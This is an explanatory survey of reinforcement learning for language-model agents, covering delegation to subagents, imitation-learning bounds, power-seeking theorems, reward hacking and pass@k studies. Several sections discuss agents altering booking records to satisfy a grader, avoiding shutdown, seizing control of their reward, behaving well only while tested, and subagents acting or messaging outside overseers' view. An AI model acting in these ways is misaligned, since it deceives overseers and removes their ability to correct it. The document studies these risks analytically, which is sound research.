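Reinforcement learning can then choose controllers instead of single moves, treating the original model as part of the environment. Suppose a task has four subgoals that take ten moves each, with four possible moves at every step. There are about $10^{24}$ possible sequences of moves, but choosing one of eight controllers for each subgoal leaves only $8^4=4{,}096$ sequences. The real advantage is smaller because a trained model does not move at random. The researchers report that this "internal" reinforcement learning solved tasks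 with rare rewards where ordinary fine-tuning failed, and that it beat an earlier hierarchical method.

The tasks strongly favour this approach, because the researchers built them from subgoals and trained the models on agents that pursued those subgoals. The controllers also learned from better demonstrations than the original model did. It remains open whether a large language model represents "find the Friday trains" similarly and whether a controller could switch that representation on. If so, an agent could pursue a subgoal for many turns without writing it down.

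### Delegating to subagents

A lead agent can also hand parts of a task to subagents, which work separately and report back, as in the agent swarm of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. To plan a trip, a lead agent might ask five subagents to find trains, hotels, museum tickets, restaurants and a way home. Each assignment works like an option. The instructions give the subgoal, the subagent's policy chooses the actions, and the option stops when the subagent sends its report or runs out of steps.

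Developers have to decide which agents to update. If they train only the lead agent and freeze the subagents, the subagents become part of the lead's environment. Their reports are observations, so the training program masks them as it masks web pages. The environment then stays the same while the lead learns, but the subagents never improve. Training may also penalize the lead for a subagent's mistake. If the hotel subagent books the wrong night, the whole trip fails, and training makes the lead's good instructions less likely.

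If developers update the subagents too, they have to decide what reward each one gets. The simplest choice is to give every agent the final reward. Suppose each of the five subagents independently succeeds at its part with a probability of 0.9, and the trip works only if all of them succeed. The trip then fails 41% of the time. When it fails, an average of 1.2 subagents have failed at their parts, so on average nearly four of the five are penalized for work they did correctly.

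Giving each subtask its own reward, as in feudal reinforcement learning, avoids this, but each subtask then needs a grader, and the results may not fit together. For example, a subagent rewarded for finding the cheapest hotel may choose one an hour from the station. The lead agent also has to adjust as the subagents change, since the same instructions may produce different results a week later.

There is still little research on how to assign credit among several agents. Only 4 of the 56 main methods in Zhang's survey deal with more than one agent. Zhang recommends testing claims about which agent deserves credit by changing a message, a role or the group of agents and seeing how the result changes.

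Delegation also limits what someone can learn from the lead agent's record. If the lead takes eight turns and each of five subagents takes sixty, the record covers 8 of 308 turns, or less than 3%. It might show an instruction to buy the cheapest train ticket and a report that the ticket cost £14, but it would not show that the subagent first bought two wrong tickets and cancelled them, or ignored a site's rules to find the fare. It would also omit any messages the subagents sent one another outside their reports.

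A grader that checks only the finished trip misses the same things. Someone with complete logs from every subagent could find them, but would have to read 308 turns instead of eight.

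## What does the theory of a static model cover, and where does it stop?

Developers train a static model to predict or imitate a fixed dataset and judge its outputs one at a time. Statistical theory gives useful guarantees for such models. Some of these guarantees also apply to agents that imitate an expert, but fewer apply to agents trained by reward.

### What a good fit to the data guarantees

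A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new cases than on its training cases. The usual bounds assume that both sets of cases are independent draws from the same distribution. If a model learns to read fares from 10,000 randomly chosen pages of a railway's website, the bound covers other pages chosen the same way, but not pages from next year's redesign.

Long texts seem to need more than this, because each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate a guarantee that covers them. Suppose $n$ independent texts come from some process $\pi^*$, and the developer picks from a finite class $\Pi$ the model $\hat\pi$ that makes those texts most probable. If the class contains $\pi^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

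$$D_H^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The Hellinger distance $D_H$ measures how far apart two distributions over whole texts are. For any score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most $D_H$ below the original process's average. With a million candidate models, 100,000 texts and $\delta=0.01$, this gap is at most about 0.019. Real networks have infinitely many possible weights, so the proof has to count candidates differently, but the bound has the same form. The bound does not include the length of the text.

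The guarantee fails if no model in the class can represent the source of the data. The best available model may have a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the source, while next-token prediction picks one whose squared distance grows like $\varepsilon^2T$ for texts of $T$ tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every training objective that sums a loss over tokens has this weakness in the worst case. Another estimator avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical. A small model that imitates a much larger one, as in the warm start of OpenWebRL, may be unable to represent the larger model's behavior.

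### Outputs as likely continuations

The simulator view, which a writer known as janus popularised in 2022, explains what a model trained on varied text does with a prompt. Many kinds of author and situation could have produced the prompt, and the model continues the text as those authors would:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the continuation, and $c$ is a kind of author or situation. If the prompt opens with a rude complaint to a railway, the author is likely to be an angry customer. The model may then write that it will never travel with the company again, even though a model doesn't travel. On this view, any goals in the text belong to the character and change with the prompt.

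Pretraining gives the view some support because the dataset is fixed. A model's predictions cannot change what it has to predict later, so training never rewards it for influencing future data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero, links self-preservation and power-seeking to goal-directed optimisation and bases its approach to safety on a predictor that has no stake in the outcome.

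Under the simulator view, a model can still produce harmful output, because the likely continuation of a fraudster's email is more fraud. The view also applies to a base model connected to a browser. The model's clicks are still likely continuations of the record so far, but they now change the website, which determines the next page the model sees.

### Errors that change the next input

Suppose a model has learned to book tickets only by copying a clerk. Its training pages are the ones the clerk reached, whereas its own clicks determine the pages it meets in use. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell about this mismatch. If the learner departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ on states that the expert visits, and each step costs between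 0 and 1, then its expected total cost over $T$ steps satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

The chance of at least one mistake in the run is at most $T\varepsilon$. After the first mistake, the learner may face pages that the clerk never saw, and may incur the maximum loss on each of up to $T$ remaining steps. Multiplying that chance by the $T$ steps gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

For some problems, the cost really does grow this way. In an example by Kääriäinen, a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. When it has to rely on its own earlier predictions, the expected number of mistakes is

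$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the learner makes about 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps and 29 in 100 steps. If someone supplied the correct previous item each time, it would make only 0.1 mistakes in 10 steps and 1 in 100.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert completes some runs, and the learner imitates them.
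2. The learner acts, and the program records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. The program adds these examples to the dataset, retrains the learner on all of it, and returns to step 2.

The learner now gets corrections on its own mistakes. After enough rounds, one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

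where $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy in the class achieves on the states from all $N$ rounds. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Picking the wrong Friday before paying might cost three extra clicks. With $u=3$, $T=100$ and an error rate of 0.01, the main extra term is 3, compared with 100 in the first bound. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ when a mistake is irreversible, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than plain imitation's. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., it did better than earlier methods.

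### Imitation can avoid the square

These results led many researchers to think that learning from recordings inevitably gets much harder as tasks get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this depends on the loss function and on the class of policies. They study the logarithmic loss, which is the one language models use. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the class contains the expert, and the policy uses the same weights at every step. The expected shortfall in reward is then of the order of

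$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded runs and $R$ is the largest possible total reward. If the only reward is 1 for a correct ticket, $R=1$ and the length of the task drops out. If every step can earn up to 1, $R=T$ and the shortfall grows linearly.

This is consistent with the earlier theorem, whose $T^2\varepsilon$ bound starts from an error rate per step and assumes the worst case after a mistake. The logarithmic loss, added up over a run, instead measures the probability the learner assigns to the expert's whole sequence of actions. A good fit therefore limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the run.

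In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that imitators did not fall further behind the expert as the horizon grew. Results for language generation were similar but less clear-cut. The gap can still grow quadratically with the horizon when the policy has separate parameters for each step, or when the expert acts partly at random and every step carries reward.

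Language-model agents meet some of these conditions, since they use one set of weights to choose every action. It is more doubtful that the policies they can represent include the expert's. A clerk may pick a train route because he knows the customer hates changing trains, and a model that sees only the screen cannot learn to do the same if the screen doesn't show that preference. So an agent may drift off course on long tasks, but the theory does not show that every agent trained by imitation will.

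### Selecting whole runs by their result

Reinforcement learning removes much of the mismatch that DAgger was designed to fix, because the agent trains on states it reaches itself. But a grader's score replaces the expert's corrections, so the agent no longer has an expert to match. A theorem guaranteeing that an imitator stays close to a careful expert therefore doesn't cover an agent that has learned to get high scores.

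Selection by result also changes which behaviour is likely. Suppose a base model makes 1,000 attempts at the ticket task. It buys the ticket through the search form in 20 of them, alters the booking record directly in 10, and fails in the other 970. The grader accepts both kinds of success. As a continuation of the task description, altering the record is a 1% event. If training reweights each run by its return, the new probability of a trajectory is

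$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau)=\frac{p_0(\tau)\,G(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}p_0(\tau')\,G(\tau')}$$

and a third of all runs now alter the record.

The simulator view can account for this single round, since the new policy produces runs that are likely *given that the grader accepted them*. Actual training repeats the process many times on fresh runs and changes weights that many tasks share, so the formula soon stops describing the result. What the base model usually writes becomes less informative with each round. Whether the agent also gains abilities the base model lacked is a separate, empirical question.

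An outcome reward applies to the whole run, so a command with bad side effects also becomes more probable if the run ends well and the grader does not check for those effects.

Generalisation theory can still cover an agent after training if each complete run is treated as one case. An evaluator can freeze the policy, draw tasks at random, and have the agent attempt each one from a fresh start. The average result then estimates performance on other tasks drawn and run the same way. The estimate no longer applies if the developer trains the agent further or the websites it uses change.

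### Risk per step and risk per run

Testing single outputs can make a long-running agent look safer than it is. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of a bad action at each step, 63% of its 100-step runs will contain at least one. To reduce that to 1% of runs, the rate per step would have to be about 0.01%.

Steps in a real run are rarely independent, so the true share of runs with a bad action may be higher or lower than the figure calculated by assuming independence. Suppose 1% of all steps across all runs are bad. If one run in a hundred is bad throughout because the agent misread the task, only 1% of runs contain a bad action. If the agent adds unwanted insurance once in every 100-step run, at the payment page, every run does.

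When one mistake leads to others, the agent takes more bad actions and usually does more damage, but the chance of at least one mistake stays the same because it depends only on the first. The chance of a first mistake can also change during a run. It may fall as the agent learns how a site works, or rise when the ordinary ways of completing the task have failed.

Evaluators can avoid these assumptions by testing complete runs. If 300 independent runs contain no bad action, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs would contain one, because at a rate of 1%, all 300 would be free of bad actions only 4.9% of the time ($0.99^{300}$). This bound applies to actual use only if the runs there resemble those in the test.

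### Why optimal policies tend to keep options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what policies that maximise different rewards in the same environment have in common. Their theorems concern finite Markov decision processes in which the agent sees the full state.

Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three states. One is shutdown, and the agent can reach the other two only by staying switched on. The agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states, and two of them give shutdown the highest reward. In the other four, the optimal policy keeps the agent switched on. With ten other final states instead of two, shutdown is best in one case in eleven.

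Turner and colleagues generalise this by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. When one set of outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many reassignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. "Most reward functions" is meant in this sense, which need not be an overwhelming majority. In *Pac-Man*, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

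They define the power of a state as the average value an agent could obtain from it across many possible rewards, leaving out the reward for the state itself:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$V_R^*$ is the value of the best policy for reward function $R$. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay in a state or move permanently to one other state, the first state has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3. Power in this sense covers any ability to reach goals, including harmless ones.

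When the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0, only the next reward counts, so having more options later does not affect the agent's choice. The result about avoiding shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward over the long run. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies with $\gamma$ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

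Trained agents are not optimal. For example, the best agent in OpenWebRL still failed a third of its test tasks. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends a power-seeking result from optimal policies to those whose value is within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best. The extended result still applies only to near-optimal policies, and an agent can be useful without coming close to the best possible return.

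In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar tried to take training into account. They assume that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they argue that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Training that never included a shutdown does little to determine the value of shutdown under the learned goal. The argument applies only if the agent has a goal of this kind, and *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

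*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that no notion of power useful for a wide range of goals can rank every pair of options. So in many situations, knowing that an agent tends to seek power is not enough to predict what it will do. Predictions are better when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, which is far from the situation of a booking agent choosing between two railway websites.

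In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises a more basic objection to counting reward functions. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the three-state example, replacing shutdown with ten such states would put the highest reward in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. By the same theorem, most reward functions would send the agent there. Either designers have an easy remedy for power-seeking, or a sensible agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, in which case we can infer little about its preferences from the number of states.

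Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearranged versions of them. A well-raised person is not likely to harm an old lady at a crossing just because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. An agent's behavior depends on which values training tends to produce, and the theorems do not model training. Avoiding shutdown is also not the same as disempowering humanity, which would require a much stronger willingness to sacrifice everything else.

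These objections are strong reasons not to use the theorems as a forecast, but they are weaker against a narrower claim about particular rewards. An agent that receives a reward of 1 only for a finished booking gets nothing if someone stops it halfway, so a policy that prevents the interruption gets a higher return if the environment allows it and the grader does not penalise it.

Thorstad's own evidence about current models is also limited. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, citing sensible moral reasons. This single answer shows that the model can recognise the problem when someone describes it, but not what an agent would do eighty steps into a task that training has rewarded it for finishing.

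### Agents that tests may be unable to clear

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) focuses on agents that could plan over long periods much better than people can. If such an agent aims to maximise its reward, and people may withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to remove their ability to do so.

A small calculation shows why the horizon matters. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 a day, and each day there is a 1% chance that people stop the reward for good. If the agent accepts this, its expected return is $1/(1-0.99\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If it tries to take control of the reward, it succeeds with probability $q$ and then receives 1 a day forever, or fails and receives nothing, for an expected return of $q/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, trying to take control has the higher expected return only if $q$ is above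 92%. With $\gamma=0.999$, $q$ only has to be above 9%.

Developers would usually check for such behaviour by testing the agent before releasing it. But a test can show whether the agent would try to escape human control only if it seems to offer a chance to do so, and offering a real chance is dangerous. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from a research centre where Cohen worked, describes the same dilemma. Evaluators could offer a fake chance, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise it and behave well until the test was over. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

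Testing becomes unreliable when the assumption behind generalisation bounds fails. A clean record in 300 test runs is evidence about later runs only if the test runs match the later ones in every way that affects the agent's behaviour. If the agent can tell test runs from later ones, its policy may respond differently to each, and more test runs of the same kind will not reveal this.

The argument is strongest for agents more capable than their evaluators. An agent that can't tell a simulated escape route from a real one can still fail a test, which gives evaluators useful evidence even when a pass would not. Current training also rewards long-term planning less than the calculation assumes. If each training run ends after thirty turns, nothing later affects its return, although developers keep lengthening the runs. The argument also assumes that the agent tries to maximise its reward.

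### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner disputes that assumption in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For the ticket agent, that would mean choosing a false entry that satisfies the grader over a real ticket that earns no score. Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents. In 2023, he added a note restricting the essay to policy-gradient methods without an environment model, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

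In the REINFORCE update, the return only scales the change in the weights. The policy doesn't need to receive the return as input or represent it. After training, the agent can keep booking tickets with no grader running. Reward shaped the agent's habits during training, but the agent may or may not have learned to seek reward.

A policy that aims at the correct ticket and one that aims at a passing score can produce the same runs and get the same updates, as long as the grader accepts exactly the correct tickets. Training then favours neither, and the outcome depends on the base model's existing tendencies and on which policy is easier to learn. If the grader also accepts some incorrect tickets and the agent sometimes finds a way to exploit this, the policy that aims at the score scores higher, and training favours it.

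However, an agent that exploits a grader's mistake is not necessarily a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. It may only have learned a trick that worked in similar tasks. Experiments on reward hacking therefore do not settle the dispute by themselves, though the exploit can do damage under either explanation.

Turner's argument also has limits within its own scope, because a network trained with PPO could learn to plan internally and aim its plans at expected reward. This is easier to imagine for language models than for game-playing networks, because language models have read about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before the training starts. If a model sometimes reasons about how the grader will score it, and those runs do better, the update makes such reasoning more common. An agent that explicitly searches for the action with the highest predicted reward, such as a planner with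 an environment model, targets reward by design.

So neither position follows from the mathematics of the update alone. Turner's definition suggests an experiment in which a trained agent repeatedly chooses between a finished task that scores 0 and an unfinished one that scores 1. If the agent kept choosing the higher score, that would be strong evidence against him, while choosing the finished task would be weaker evidence for him, because the agent might have recognised the experiment.

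## Does reinforcement learning give a model behaviour it did not have?

Reinforcement learning could change the ticket agent in three ways. It could make existing behaviour more frequent, so that an agent that picked the right Friday once in five attempts now picks it nine times in ten. It could combine known skills in a new order, for example by looking up a railcard's rules on one site and using them to search for fares on another. Or it could create a skill that the base model lacked, such as writing queries in a language invented after the base model was trained.

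Even if training only makes existing behaviour more frequent, testing the base model may not show developers what the agent will do. A behaviour can be so rare in the base model that no ordinary test would find it.

### How a rare behaviour becomes common

Many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If $p_0(\tau)$ is the base model's probability of producing trajectory $\tau$, training looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

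$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}[R(\tau)]-\beta\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log\frac{p(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets how much this costs. To find the best $p$, define

$$p^*(\tau)=\frac{p_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\tau'}p_0(\tau')\,e^{R(\tau')/\beta}$$

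Solving this for $R(\tau)$ and substituting the result turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log\frac{p(\tau)}{p^*(\tau)}$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The sum is another KL divergence, which is never negative, so the objective is highest when $p=p^*$. The new probability of a run is therefore proportional to its old probability times $e^{R/\beta}$.

Suppose the base model alters the booking record directly in one run out of 10,000. The grader gives that run a reward of 1 and every other run 0. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor $e^{10}$ is about 22,026, and the new probability is

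$$\frac{0.0001\times 22{,}026}{0.0001\times 22{,}026+0.9999}=\frac{2.2026}{3.2025}\approx 0.69$$

Reinforcement learning has raised the share of runs that show the behaviour from 0.01% to 69%. It has not made any impossible run possible, because a run with a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever the reward. However, a test of the base model with 300 runs would have had a 97% chance of missing the behaviour.

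The result depends heavily on $\beta$, with the behaviour reaching only 1.5% of runs at $\beta=0.2$ but more than 99.99% at $\beta=0.05$. It also depends on what else earns reward. If the base model books the ticket properly in 1% of runs and the grader accepts those too, proper booking remains 100 times as common as altering the record, which ends up at about 1% of runs. A rare trick therefore grows most on tasks where the agent rarely succeeds in other ways, or where the trick scores higher than the alternatives.

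The formula describes the best policy under the penalty, but training may never reach that policy. An algorithm can reinforce the trick only after the agent has tried it, and at this rate the first try takes 10,000 runs on average. The main training stage of OpenWebRL, with about 54,000 runs, would contain about five examples if the rate stayed the same. The formula is exact only when the website always responds to an action in the same way, since an agent cannot choose among random responses. Some developers leave the penalty out, and then nothing in the objective keeps the agent near the base model.

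### Giving the base model many attempts

To see whether a trained model has gained an ability, researchers often compare it with a base model that gets many attempts. The measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a task that a model solves with probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers estimate it by sampling $n$ attempts, with $n\ge k$, and counting the $c$ successes:

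$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain no success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@3 is $1-56/120$, or 53%.

Suppose a base model solves each of two booking tasks 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its average pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

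Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared several base models with versions trained on automatically checked answers. The trained versions were better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$.

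They also trained a model with 7 billion parameters themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

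On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a similar base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

With enough attempts, a model may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved. Excluding one unclear case, five of the six problems had at least one valid solution. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

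The six algorithms tested gave similar results. Making the trained model's output as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the loss. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although such a penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's range. Imitating a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised success at every value of $k$.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. Here too, training had mostly made existing solutions more frequent. The paper also found that longer training added a modest gain in reasoning on top of a much larger gain from better-formatted answers.

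Pass@k has a weakness as a measure of ability, because any model that gives every token some probability will write any solution given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues accept this, but their argument relies on the base models succeeding within a practical number of attempts. Their sampling also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which made some solutions impossible to produce.

### Longer training and partial credit

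Yue and colleagues' training run stopped at 450 steps, and they left open whether further training could eventually take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, tested prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the longer training expanded what a model could solve on tasks where the base model was poor, specifically puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. Sun and colleagues add that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell how the model found a new strategy.

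A more controlled test is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots by their coloured tape. The test turns the game into a new programming language and uses newly written puzzles, so pretraining could not have included the solutions. In one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each problem.

Ordinary GRPO made no progress, because every attempt earned a reward of 0. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with hardly any programs passing every test. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

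This is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can create a skill, though it does not prove that the base model had no chance of success. With 100 test problems and 128 failed attempts on each, the base model failed 12,800 times. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average would still have a 28% chance of failing all of them.

The two stages also show how a skill can develop in small steps. After each update the agent samples from its new policy, so programs that the base model would almost never write can become ordinary variations on what the agent writes now. Partial credit rewards the early variations, but it was not enough on a harder family of puzzles, where the share of complete solutions stayed at zero. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles resembled the target. Puzzles about matching colour patterns helped,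 while equally difficult ones about reading colours as numbers did not.

### Combining known skills

Experiments on combining skills have produced conflicting results, partly because they trained models on different things. In *OMEGA* (2025), a model practised separate mathematical skills and often scored above 69% on each, but the gains did not carry over reliably to problems that needed two skills at once. Accuracy usually stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

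Sun and colleagues got better results with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Their model practised six features separately, such as gravity and moving boxes. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of them, compared with almost none before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can simply join two modules. The success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as a ball moving in a perfectly repeating path.

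Training on combined problems helps more than training on separate ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems, joined so that the answer to the first became part of the second, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the separate problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training, models reused parts of earlier solutions in larger problems and in arrangements they had not seen.

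Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn to combine skills without any examples. Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can teach this if the model already has the separate skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) found otherwise with chains of algebra problems. Models that had first imitated solutions to two-part chains improved on chains of three to five parts, but models that had mastered only the separate parts did not improve at all. This may be because the second group's attempts at whole chains almost never succeeded, so training had little to reinforce.

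The same problem arises with tools. An agent may know how to search a database and how to change a calendar entry, yet fail to use the search result in the entry. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) therefore recommends training on complete tasks. It found that practice on combined problems also improved the separate skills.

### How far the mathematics results apply to agents

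When a model solves a problem without tools, the solution can come only from the question and the model's weights. A tool adds outside information, such as a train ticket price published this morning. But a base model with the same browser could retrieve that price too, so a fair comparison has to give the base model and the trained model the same tools.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, made this comparison for agents with a search tool. They extended pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt may use the tool up to $T$ times. More attempts cannot always make up for fewer searches per attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to identify the director before searching for their nationality, so one search is not enough unless the model already knows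 part of the answer.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 200 questions, then tested it on 100 questions that needed two linked searches. With 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the base model solved 77 questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the base model had missed and failed one that the base model had solved. A model trained to imitate expert searches for the same 200 questions solved 73.

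Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but the numbers are too small to establish this. If six questions were each solved by only one of the two models, and chance decided which, the trained model would solve at least five of them 11% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems, where the agents had no tool and training should have made no difference, three problems were solved only by the trained model and three only by the base model. The base model would also be more likely than not to fail all 64 attempts at a question it answers correctly 1% of the time.

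The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is clearer. The reward-trained agent solved nine questions that the imitation-trained agent missed, and the reverse happened on only one question. The imitation-trained agent's searches had also become much less varied, with about 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the reward-trained agent.

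Zhai and colleagues' analysis suggests that training shifted the agent towards strategies the base model already used, which is closer to making behaviour more frequent than to creating it. Even that effect was small, since with a single attempt the trained agent did slightly worse than the base model (33.5% compared with 36.3%).

### Exploring with strategies

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence from four kinds of agent task. In its method, the model writes a short strategy before each action. The strategy is sampled with more randomness than the action, so attempts differ in what they try to achieve, not just in how they word a command. In some attempts, the model also sees a strategy that failed earlier on the same task and has to criticise it and propose another.

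One phone task required changing a file's type from .md to .txt. With ordinary sampling, the model kept tapping slightly different points on the file name, but with varied strategies, it sometimes tapped the menu that changed the type.

On difficult programming tasks, the base model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. With strategy-guided exploration, a reinforcement learning method, the trained model solved 73% in a single attempt, while the best of the other reinforcement learning methods reached 64%. Strategy-guided exploration also exceeded the base model's success rate over many attempts in a simulated household. On a set of phone tasks and another of tool-calling tasks, single-attempt success stayed below that rate, though Szot and colleagues report that the trained agents exceeded it when they too had several attempts.

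These comparisons use the training tasks. The researchers also measured single-attempt success on tasks that the agents had not practised, in per cent:

| Tasks | Base model | GRPO | Strategy-guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 |
| Phone apps | 16.7 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| Simulated household | 42.6 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| Tool calls | 47.8 | 49.3 | 66.6 |

The agents clearly learned something that transfers to new tasks, but the table does not show that it was a new skill, because it covers only one attempt by the base model at each task.

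The 69% ceiling also depends on how the researchers sampled from the base model. When they used more randomness for strategies than for actions, the untrained model solved more programming problems within 16 attempts. It might therefore have solved some tasks above the ceiling with different sampling. Whether the method helps also depends on the base model. On the hardest programming problems, a model with 600 million parameters scored close to zero with or without the method.

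Yue and colleagues' result partly carries over to agents. Ordinary GRPO stayed below the base model's ceiling in all four settings, as it had in mathematics, but better exploration could raise agents above that ceiling in some of them.

### Experience and the limits of human data

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents will pass the limits of human data by learning mainly from their own actions. Human text records what people already know, so a system that imitates it can learn little beyond that. An agent's experience keeps growing, and as the agent improves, it reaches new situations it can learn from. They also want reward to come from measured results in the world, because a human judge may reject a good idea that nobody has tried. AlphaGo Zero is a precedent, since it learned Go without any human games.

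Yue and colleagues give two reasons why language models may not follow that path. The number of possible texts is vastly larger than the number of moves in Go, so a language model has to start from pretraining, which limits its exploration. Most of its attempts resemble what the base model would write, and those that differ more usually fail, so training makes them even less likely. Go also has exact rules for deciding who won, while many web tasks rely on a judge that makes mistakes.

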